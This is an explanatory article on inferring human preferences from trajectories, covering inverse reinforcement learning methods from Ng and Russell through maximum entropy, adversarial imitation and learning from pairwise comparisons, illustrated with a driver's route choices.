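# Inferring human preferences from trajectories: how preference models are learned and where they fail

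## What does it mean to infer a preference from a trajectory?

Preference inference means using a record of what a person does to work out what they want. The record may be a taxi's GPS log, a video of someone guiding a robot arm, or a list of someone's answers about which of two clips is better. A learning program uses the record to build a preference model, a function that scores or ranks courses of action by how much the person probably prefers them. Another program can then search for a course of action with a high score.

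Economists and computer scientists came to this problem separately. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they arrived at similar mathematics. Computer scientists use the term inverse reinforcement learning for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour. People do not behave optimally, and much of the later work tries to account for this.

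### States, actions and returns

In a drive across town, the state is the situation at one moment, such as the road segment the car is on. An action is what the driver does in that state, such as turning left. The trajectory is the whole drive, as a sequence of states and actions. A plan is a candidate trajectory that nobody has carried out yet, such as the route a navigation app proposes. The scene is the setting, which includes the layout of the roads, the objects and other people on them, and the camera's viewpoint if there is a camera. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state.

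A reward function gives a score to each step, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those scores. Many treatments shrink the rewards of later steps by a discount factor, but this is unnecessary for a short drive. Some researchers use costs instead of rewards, which only flips the sign.

Suppose a driver can reach work by three routes. Route A takes 20 minutes and has 2 hard turns, route B takes 16 minutes and has 6, and route C takes 30 minutes and has 1. The driver's reward is −0.1 for each minute and −0.2 for each hard turn, so one hard turn is as bad as two extra minutes. Route A has a return of 20 × (−0.1) + 2 × (−0.2) = −2.4, route B has −2.8, and route C has −3.2. This driver is better off on route A because it has the highest return, even though route B is faster.

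### Why infer the reward at all?

With only two features, an engineer could write down −0.1 and −0.2 directly, but would still have to guess how many minutes a turn is worth. Driving involves many more aims, and Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives it as an example of a task where it is hard to say exactly how the aims should trade off. Ziebart et al.'s *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that demonstrating behaviour is often less work than tuning the parameters that would produce it.

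A preference for the fastest route explains drivers' choices poorly. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to pick routes between familiar places under six conditions, such as rush hour and fresh snow. For the pair of places the students knew best, only 6 students chose the same route under all six conditions.

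Barnes and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learning a reward function from 110 million trips. They counted how often the top-scoring route exactly matched the traveller's actual route. For driving worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of the time. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised that to 42.8%, and the learned reward reached 49.6%. However, the trips all came from people with navigation switched on, and some of them may have been following the app's suggestions, so agreement with their routes is decent but imperfect evidence of what they wanted.

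### Inferring is not copying

A program could copy the driver without inferring a reward, turning left wherever the driver turned left before. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, and it produces a policy. The policy can work well where the driver goes often, but elsewhere the program has little or nothing to copy.

Ziebart and colleagues compared imitation with preference inference on GPS logs from 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. Their imitation model counted the turns drivers had taken at each junction on the way to each part of town, then recommended the most probable route. On trips held back from training, its routes matched the drivers' real ones for about 62% of the distance, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route and 82.6% for a model that inferred drivers' preferences among kinds of road and turn. The imitation model was a simple table of counts with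 no information about road types, so the 20-point gap does not measure the general advantage of inference over imitation. But the result does show why inferring the reasons behind a turn might be useful, since a dislike of small, slow streets also applies in districts the driver has never entered.

The same goes for changes in the environment. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that even a slight change, such as in how reliably actions have their intended effect, can make a copied policy fail while the reward function remains usable. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark's tax on new cars had been very high for a long time and had varied little, so past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists who had estimated what car buyers want could calculate the effect of a lower tax.

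Inferring a reward function can also be more practical than learning a policy. A route-finding policy has to cover every combination of current road and destination, whereas a reward function needs only one score per road segment and turn. Barnes and colleagues could therefore compute the scores once, store them, and handle each request with a fast search over the road map. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This is true only if the reward function is correct, and an incorrect one transfers just as easily.

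### The human model

Nobody observes a reward. To get from behaviour back to wants, a program needs a human model, meaning an assumption about how what a person wants gives rise to what the person does or says. If the assumption were that people always take the best option, one trip on route B would prove that the driver does not have the reward given above. Researchers mostly assume something looser, called Boltzmann rationality: better options are exponentially more likely, but any option can occur. For a trajectory τ with return R(τ),

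P(τ) = exp(β · R(τ)) / Σ exp(β · R(τ′)),

where the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ that the person could have chosen. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, β = 0 gives completely random choice, and as β grows without limit the choice becomes optimal every time. For the three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Hard turns | Return | Probability, β = 0 | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 5 |
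|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | −2.4 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| B | 16 | 6 | −2.8 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| C | 30 | 1 | −3.2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

With β = 1, the driver takes the best route slightly less than half the time.

Inference uses the formula in reverse, going from an observed choice to the reward that might explain it. With β = 1, a second driver who cares just as much about time but not at all about turns would take route A with probability 0.35. Seeing someone take A therefore favours the turn-averse reward over the time-only reward, but only by 0.47 to 0.35, so a program needs to observe many trips.

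*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces choice models of this family back to psychology in the 1920s; reward learning typically replaces the utility of an option with the return of a trajectory. The formula has at least two derivations, which make quite different assumptions about the person choosing. In the one Rawat and Rust set out, the driver always picks the best option, but the observer can't see part of what makes it best. If those hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start instead from a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average, and show that the formula describes such a person while assuming as little else as possible.

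The driver chooses B on 32% of mornings, and the formula fits equally well whether those choices are lapses or have a reason missing from the data, such as a child to drop off. The difference matters once somebody acts on the result. If the choices are lapses, an app should recommend A every day. If the driver had a reason, that recommendation is wrong on about a third of mornings or more.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality does not in itself model learning or exploration. A newcomer might try route C once to see what it is like, but the model treats that choice as a noisy attempt at the best route.

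### Demonstrations, comparisons and labels

Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, and the kinds differ mainly in what the set contains.

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces by doing the task. The alternatives are all the other trajectories the person could have produced, but they aren't recorded. A demonstration is informative because it suggests the person preferred it to many alternatives at once, but it is risky to interpret because the program has to infer what those alternatives were. If the driver has never heard of route A, a trip on route B shows only that the driver preferred B to C.

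In a comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks one, so the options are explicit. The driver with β = 1 picks A over B with probability 0.60. A comparison only gives information about preferences over the ways the two trajectories differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug. If both paths reach the goal and only one crosses the rug, the choice shows whether the person wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not how much they value reaching the goal. A demonstration in the same room shows both. In their simulations, demonstrations were more useful early on, when the program had little information about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

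In the simplest data, a person watches one trajectory and labels it good or bad. The label probably doesn't measure the return directly. Jeon and colleagues cite empirical work in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, so they interpret "bad" as a choice of the expected trajectory over the actual one. If so, a passenger with our driver's reward calls route B good with probability 0.60 after expecting C but 0.40 after expecting A, even though the passenger's preferences are the same in both cases.

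Training methods cover how a program fits a reward function to demonstrations, or trains a trajectory classifier (a preference model that distinguishes preferred trajectories from others) on comparisons and labels.

### What people do with the learned model

The most direct use of a preference model is to score candidate plans and carry out the best one, as a navigation app does with routes. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error to raise its return. Here the preference model supplies the rewards, and people call it a reward model. Rawat and Rust borrow the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, tasks with no obvious reward function.

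A preference model can also filter training data. Barnes and colleagues used fixed rules to remove trips with loops, poor GPS quality or unusual length before training, and a learned score could do the same where no simple rule exists. A preference model can also detect failures, so that the system raises an alarm or hands control to a person when a robot's attempt scores badly.

Planning and reinforcement learning require a much more reliable preference model than filtering and failure detection do, because they search for trajectories that score well instead of only scoring ones that already exist.

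### Where error can enter

A person's behaviour can be a poor guide to their preferences even when the log records it accurately. The driver may take B out of habit, or without knowing that a faster road has opened. Someone comparing two clips may miss a near-collision at the edge of the frame.

Errors can also enter when a program infers preferences from behaviour. It may have too few trips, lack a feature that drivers care about, or make wrong assumptions about which options drivers had or how people choose. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of human choice may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Barnes and colleagues concede that their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want, despite their efforts to remove noisy and sub-optimal routes. In Nottingham, for example, the map data wrongly marked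 a stretch of road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers went through anyway, and the program learned a large positive reward for that stretch. The reward fixed the routing, but it made up for an error in the map, so it is poor evidence that drivers especially like that road.

The remaining place where errors can arise is between the model and the optimised plan. Suppose the program has learned −0.1 per minute and −0.2 per turn exactly, and its scores for A, B and C are all correct. A search over the whole map then finds a 12-minute route with a single hard turn, which cuts through a hospital's ambulance bay. Its score is −1.4, far better than A's. No driver in the data ever considered that route, so the program never learned to penalise it, and the search selects it because the penalty is missing.

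## How can a preference be inferred from demonstrations alone?

In the route example so far, the driver's penalties were given as −0.1 for each minute and −0.2 for each hard turn. A program that has only a log of the driver's trips must infer those numbers. The earliest method assumes that the driver always takes the best route, while later methods allow for trips when the driver doesn't.

### Rewards that would make the behaviour optimal

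In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assume that a person follows an optimal policy and work out which reward functions would make that policy optimal.

Let m be the penalty for a minute and h the penalty for a hard turn, and suppose the driver always takes route A. A's total penalty must be no higher than B's, so 20m + 2h ≤ 16m + 6h, which means h ≥ m. It must also be no higher than C's, so 20m + 2h ≤ 30m + h, which means h ≤ 10m. A hard turn could therefore be as bad as anywhere from one to ten extra minutes.

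A real drive involves many decisions, so the general condition compares actions in each state. Let V(s) be the value of a state, meaning the discounted return the person can expect from there on by following the demonstrated policy. If rewards depend only on the state, the current reward is the same whatever the person does next, and only the next states matter. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting condition. For every state s and every alternative action a,

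Σ P(s′ | s, demonstrated action) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where both sums run over the possible next states s′. In words, the demonstrated action must lead to states that are at least as valuable on average as those any other action leads to.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because it makes every policy equally good and therefore optimal. To avoid such useless answers, Ng and Russell choose the reward that maximises the gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next-best one, summed over all states. They cap the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward would otherwise double the gap. They also penalise large rewards, which favours solutions that are zero in most states. The values are linear in the rewards, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the answer.

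If we cap the driver's penalties at 0.2 and leave out the extra penalty on size, the margin is widest at about 0.07 per minute and 0.2 per hard turn. A hard turn is then as bad as 2.8 minutes, while the driver's true figure is 2. But the method gives 2.8 for anyone who always takes A, including someone who finds a hard turn as bad as nine minutes. Choosing the widest margin is a reasonable way to break ties, but it adds no evidence about the driver.

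The method has more trouble with inconsistent behaviour. Suppose that over ten mornings the driver takes A five times, B three times and C twice. For all ten choices to be optimal, the three routes must have equal returns. This requires both h = m and h = 10m, which only the zero reward satisfies.

### Matching feature counts

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) set the easier goal of doing as well as the demonstrator without necessarily finding the demonstrator's reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features the program can measure, such as minutes and hard turns. A trajectory's feature counts are the totals of those features, so route A's are (20, 2).

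Over the ten mornings, the driver's trips average 20.8 minutes and 3.0 hard turns, so the average return is 20.8 × (−0.1) + 3.0 × (−0.2) = −2.68. Any program with the same averages also gets −2.68. If the driver's weights were −0.5 and 0 instead, both would get −10.4. The two returns are equal for every possible pair of weights, so a program can match the driver's performance even if the driver's weights are unknown.

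Approximate matching works too. Write μ for the average feature counts of the program's policy, μ_E for the demonstrator's and w for the true weights. Then

|w · μ − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ − μ_E‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. If the weights have length at most 1 and the feature counts are within ε of each other, the returns are within ε too.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary one and repeats a loop. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. The loop stops when no weights give the demonstrator a lead of more than ε. The algorithm then mixes the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities chosen to bring the averages as close as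 possible to the demonstrator's.

They also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With k features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ and an accepted failure probability δ, it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, so a bigger city doesn't by itself require more demonstrations. But the bound is very conservative. With 22 features and a 5% chance of failure, it requires about 30,000 demonstrations to come within a tenth of the largest possible return. The guarantee also weakens if the person cares about something outside the features, and it weakens more as the largest reward the features fail to capture grows.

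Toussaint (2024) points out in *Inverse RL* that this method takes only the average feature counts from the demonstrations. If we add a route D that takes 18 minutes and has 4 hard turns, a driver who always takes D has the same averages as one who alternates between A and B. A program that matches those averages could reproduce either pattern or a blend of the two, and Abbeel and Ng's method doesn't specify which. Matching also reproduces the demonstrator's poor choices, because the goal is to do as well as the demonstrator.

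### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by choosing the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature counts. Entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), is higher when probability is spread more evenly. For averages of 18 minutes and 4 hard turns, this distribution assigns a probability of one-third each to A, B and D, because the averages give no reason to favour any of them.

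The general solution takes a little calculus. We want the probabilities P(τ) that maximise entropy, subject to two constraints: the expected feature counts Σ P(τ) f(τ) must equal the demonstrated ones, f̃, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Give the first constraint a vector of Lagrange multipliers θ and the second a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

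−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ′)).

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with β folded into the weights, and the multipliers θ are the reward weights. Here the observer arrives at the formula by assuming no more than the averages show, so it isn't a claim about how drivers actually decide.

The program still has to find θ. The weights that match the feature counts are also the ones that make the logged trips most probable, so it can climb the average log-probability of the trips, θ · f̃ − log Z(θ). The gradient of this function is

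f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

or demonstrated feature counts minus expected ones. When actions have certain outcomes the function has no false peaks, so small steps uphill lead towards the best weights.

Suppose the current guess for the weights is (−0.1, −0.2) and the driver always takes A. The demonstrated counts are (20, 2). The current weights give A, B and C probabilities of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the expected counts are about (20.9, 3.1). The gradient is therefore about (−0.9, −1.1). The driver spends less time and makes fewer hard turns than the current weights predict, so both penalties should grow. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become about (−0.19, −0.31), and the probability of A rises from 0.47 to 0.55.

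For this driver, the process never ends. The averages are exactly (20, 2) only if the chance of A is 100%, and no finite weights produce that, so the weights keep growing in magnitude. Programmers usually prevent this by adding a penalty on large weights. For the inconsistent driver from the ten mornings, the weights settle at about −0.12 per minute and −0.24 per hard turn.

A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two passes. The first works backwards from the destination and adds up the exponentiated returns of all the ways to finish the trip from each junction. These totals give the probability of each turn. The second pass works forwards from the origin and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of times the driver takes each road.

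The derivation needs a correction when an action's outcome depends partly on chance. Rawat and Rust explain that the entropy of whole trajectories includes randomness from the environment, which biases the model towards risky choices. In 2010, Ziebart and co-workers corrected this by using causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's actions.

### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the taxi drivers' GPS logs from 12 weeks of driving around Pittsburgh. The road map had over 300,000 segments. They divided the logs into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403 trips. The 22 features covered road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. To save time, the program considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes.

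For each test trip, every method received the start and the destination and predicted the route:

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action choice model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-by-action model's learned costs, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

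Maximum entropy matched 6.4 percentage points more of the distance drivers travelled than the fastest route did. The best route under the preferences learned by the action-by-action model was already 5.4 points ahead of the fastest route, so most of the gain came from learning drivers' preferences at all, and about one point came from the maximum-entropy formula. Maximum entropy matched nearly 80% of the distance on average, not nearly 80% of paths as Rawat and Rust write, and it matched less than 90% of the distance on nearly half of the trips.

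Ziebart and colleagues also used the model's probabilities to predict which of five destinations a driver was heading for. Driving west is an inefficient way to reach a destination in the east, so each block driven west makes eastern destinations less likely.

### A distribution over rewards

All the methods so far return one set of weights, with no measure of uncertainty. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts with a prior, which is how plausible each reward function is before seeing the trips, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed trips under that reward function.

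Suppose there are only two candidates, the turn-averse reward (−0.1, −0.2) and a time-only reward (−0.1, 0), each with a prior probability of 0.5. The probability of the turn-averse reward is 0.57 after one trip on A, and 0.73 after the ten mornings with five As, three Bs and two Cs. A hundred trips in the same proportions would raise it above 0.999. A method that returned only the more probable candidate would give the same answer after ten trips as after a hundred.

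With many features there are too many candidate rewards to list, so programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward roughly in proportion to its probability. The resulting distribution represents uncertainty only among rewards the prior includes. If those rewards depend only on minutes and turns, the distribution can narrow to a small range for both penalties and still include no uncertainty about whether to penalize driving through an ambulance bay.

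The earliest method, Ng and Russell's margin rule, can also be read in Bayesian terms. Rawat and Rust report that it picks the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which treats rewards close to zero as the most plausible. The rule therefore assumes that only a few states matter much.

Ramachandran and Amir's version has its own weakness because it applies the Boltzmann formula separately at each junction. If one road leads straight to the destination, another later forks into two, and all three paths have the same return, the formula splits the probability evenly at the first junction and again at the fork. The direct path therefore gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias. Their model compares whole trajectories, so it gives each path a third.

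Bayesian inference doesn't depend on that choice of formula. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) applies it to trajectories from a large Brazilian city, assuming that drivers choose optimally for reasons that are partly hidden. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of this approach.

### The link to discrete choice

Economists had used the same human model since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. One of the early examples is Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines. Choices look random because of influences the economist can't see. If these hidden influences are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution of standard size, the value of a state is

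V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]),

where the sum runs over the available actions and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. The probability of an action is

P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s)).

The causal-entropy version of inverse reinforcement learning leads to the same two equations. Rawat and Rust show that the entropy term in the computer scientists' version equals the average benefit that the economists' decision-maker gets from the hidden influences. The two fields also fit their models in the same way, because maximising the probability of the observed choices matches the feature counts.

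Transport researchers have a third version, recursive logit, which predicts a route one road at a time. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in their review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, find that all three versions use the same equation for V under stated assumptions. They warn that this doesn't make the learned quantities interchangeable, and that a reward that reproduces today's routes may not predict what drivers would do after a new toll or a road closure. They also find that evidence about real interventions and transfer to other road networks is still limited.

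Transport researchers have also studied a problem with overlapping routes. Suppose a map contains a near-copy of route A that differs by one side street. The driver's real options have hardly changed, but the formula treats the copy as a separate option, so the probability of choosing either one is 0.64, up from 0.47 for route A alone. Tran and colleagues describe several corrections, such as adjusting a route's score for the roads it shares with others.

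### Classification and regression

Classic maximum-entropy methods must recalculate the value of every state each time they adjust the weights, and they need to know how likely each action is to lead to each next state. This is slow or impossible for large problems. Some methods replace the exact calculation with neural networks and sampled trajectories. Others use an idea that Hotz and Miller published in economics in 1993, which is to estimate how often people choose each action and then infer the reward.

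*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops the second idea. The first step is to train an ordinary classifier to predict the person's action from the state. The logarithm of the predicted probability is already a reward function that reproduces the behaviour. For the driver with β = 1, the logarithms for routes A, B and C are −0.75, −1.15 and −1.55, while the true returns are −2.4, −2.8 and −3.2. Each logarithm is 1.65 higher than the true return, so the differences between routes are correct.

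Even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, so an analyst has to add an assumption to choose among the rewards that remain possible. The analyst might assume that doing nothing has a reward of zero, or fix the average reward in each state. If we know that A's return is −2.4, we can subtract 1.65 from all three logarithms to get the other two returns.

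With a single choice of route, the second step consists only of that subtraction. When one decision affects later ones, the logarithm combines an action's immediate reward with the value of the state it leads to. The program separates them with a series of regressions. Each regression predicts the current score plus the discounted scores that follow, using the previous regression's predictions for the later scores. Subtracting the right average in each state then gives the reward. Both steps can use standard machine-learning tools, and neither requires an explicit model of how actions change the state.

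In simulations, the method did better than DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies heavily on observations of one reference action. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's mean squared error was above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5. With only 200 trajectories and about five times as many other actions as reference actions, DeepPQR's error was 2.60 and the new method's was 0.91. The new method's estimated rewards had a correlation of 0.66 with the true ones in that setting.

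These tests could measure error because the researchers had written the true reward themselves and the simulated decision-maker followed the assumed formula. The method is also least stable when behaviour is very consistent. If a driver almost never takes route C, the data contain little information about whether its probability is 1% or 0.01%. The logarithms of those probabilities are −4.6 and −9.2, so the recovered reward depends heavily on which one the classifier estimates.

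## How is a classifier trained to tell preferred trajectories from others?

The methods described so far look for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal or probable. A trajectory classifier instead learns to distinguish between trajectories. It might train on a mix of drives by a person and a computer to predict who drove, or on pairs of drives to predict which one the person preferred. Its predicted probabilities can then serve as a reward.

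### Demonstrations against other trajectories

This approach comes from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trained two neural networks against each other: a generator that makes artificial images, and a discriminator that estimates the probability that an image is real. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced the generator with a policy and the real images with an expert's demonstrations. The aim was to avoid the heavy computation of earlier methods, many of which solve a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward.

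Let p_E(τ) be the probability that the demonstrator produces trajectory τ, and p_π(τ) the probability that the policy does. The discriminator's output D(τ) is its estimate of the probability that τ is a demonstration. With equal numbers of examples from both sources, training maximises

Σ [p_E(τ) · log D(τ) + p_π(τ) · log(1 − D(τ))].

Each trajectory has its own term, so we can maximise the terms separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D(τ) to zero gives

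p_E(τ) / D(τ) − p_π(τ) / (1 − D(τ)) = 0,

and therefore

D(τ) = p_E(τ) / (p_E(τ) + p_π(τ)).

The odds that τ is a demonstration are D(τ) / (1 − D(τ)) = p_E(τ) / p_π(τ). The log-odds, log p_E(τ) − log p_π(τ), are positive for trajectories that the demonstrator produces more often than the policy does.

Suppose the policy starts by choosing among the driver's three routes at random:

| Route | Driver's probability | Policy's probability | D | Log-odds |
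|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.39 | −0.45 |

If the log-odds are its reward, the policy will take route A more often and route C less often. The log-odds of neighbouring routes differ by 0.4, as do the driver's returns of −2.4, −2.8 and −3.2. These differences match because this driver follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and the policy initially chooses each route equally often.

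If the policy simply maximised this reward, it would always take A. But the driver takes A only 47% of the time, so a retrained discriminator would give A log-odds of −0.75, and the policy would have to take A less often. Training therefore alternates between updating the discriminator and changing the policy slightly. The average log-odds over the policy's own trips is −0.05 for the random policy, −0.75 for the policy that always takes A, and zero for one that matches the driver. Zero is the highest possible average, because the average is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes training on log-odds in these terms.

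Ho and Ermon's own reward, −log(1 − D), is slightly different, but it also rises with D and leads to the same match. Their discriminator takes one state and action at a time as input, so the policy has to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. They cite a theorem by Syed and colleagues that only one policy can produce a given set of these frequencies. This is stricter than matching feature counts, because a classifier given the roads as input can distinguish a driver who always takes the 18-minute route D from one who alternates between A and B.

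These results assume unlimited data and a discriminator that can represent any function. With a finite set of demonstrations, a policy that matched them exactly would never do anything the expert did not do in the recordings. Ho and Ermon rely on neural networks to generalise between similar states, which works only if the networks generalise sensibly.

The adversarial method was tested on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. On the harder tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while a policy trained to copy the expert's actions never exceeded 60%. Copying needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching with a simple arm. The adversarial method also needed about as much practice in the simulator as training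 the expert with the true reward. All the experts were programs that maximised a fixed reward, so the tests provide little evidence about how the method would work with inconsistent human demonstrators.

A discriminator can work without recorded actions, which is useful when the only demonstrations are videos. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) explains that matching the states an expert visits does not generally guarantee similar behaviour. Matching the changes from one state to the next is stricter, but it assumes the learner can make the same movements as the expert.

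### Keeping the reward after training

Once the policy matches the demonstrator, p_π(τ) = p_E(τ), and the optimal discriminator outputs p_E(τ) / (2p_E(τ)) = 1/2 for every trajectory. The log-odds are then zero everywhere, and the discriminator can't do better than guessing. This is a success if the aim is to imitate the driver. But a navigation app that scored routes with the finished discriminator would rate them all the same, because what the program learned about the driver is now in the policy.

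Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by building the policy's probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The program already knows π, so it only has to learn f. The log-odds are now f(s, a) − log π(a | s). When D reaches one half, f equals log π, which still differs between actions. For the driver's three routes, f would be −0.75, −1.15 and −1.55. These are the same numbers that a classifier gets by directly predicting the driver's choices, and they have the correct differences.

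*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proves that training a discriminator of this kind on whole trajectories is equivalent to a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning that uses sampled trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that learning from whole trajectories was very noisy in practice, so they switched to single steps.

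With single steps, f combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes next. Fu and colleagues separate the two by writing

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s),

where g estimates the reward and h the value of a state. If actions have certain outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant. On standard control tasks, the method imitated experts about as well as Ho and Ermon's. It did far better when the researchers changed the environment and trained a new policy, since it had a reward function to train with. Control engineers still use it: *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) is a recent example.

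### Pairwise comparisons

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate but easy to recognise. Few people could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Bradley and Terry published the usual model for such judgements in 1952. If trajectories 1 and 2 have returns R₁ and R₂, the probability that the person prefers trajectory 1 is

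P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. The odds of preferring trajectory 1 are exp(R₁) / exp(R₂), so the log-odds are R₁ − R₂. Route A's return is 0.4 higher than route B's, so the driver prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60.

To learn the returns, a program minimises the loss

−Σ [μ · log P(1 ≻ 2) + (1 − μ) · log P(2 ≻ 1)],

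which sums over all the comparisons. The label μ is 1 if the person picked trajectory 1, 0 if they picked trajectory 2, and 1/2 if they called it a tie. If the program predicts A with probability 0.60, the loss is 0.51 when the driver picks A and 0.91 when the driver picks B. Each answer also pushes the estimated difference in return by the size of the prediction error. Here the push is 0.40 upwards for an A and 0.60 downwards for a B. These pushes cancel out if the driver picks A 60% of the time, and the estimate stays at the correct difference of 0.4.

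The loss depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' returns, so adding 5 to both wouldn't change it. Comparisons can therefore show that one trajectory is better than another, but not whether either is good. However, the learned returns don't shrink as the policy improves, whereas an ordinary discriminator's log-odds do.

### Deep reinforcement learning from comparisons

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons in small problems with hand-designed features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to neural networks that learn directly from a robot's state or a game's screen.

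The program starts with an untrained policy and asks a person to compare clips of its behaviour. Three processes then run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward predicted by a reward model. The second selects new pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to the person. The third keeps refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. As the policy learns to reach new situations, the person also compares clips of those.

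The clips last one or two seconds. The person picks one, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. The label covers the whole clip, but the reward model has to score each step. It can do this because a step that is good in one clip will probably appear in other preferred clips.

Christiano and colleagues modified the basic formula by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference in return. Without this adjustment, one careless answer about an obvious case could greatly increase the loss.

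They also trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their predictions. The program showed people the pairs on which these models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random, even though it seems like a good way to save people's time.

The main experiments used tasks with a known reward. The researchers hid this reward from the program and used it only to measure performance. They also removed clues that could reveal it. In some standard robot tasks, for example, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which would have shown the program that falling matters.

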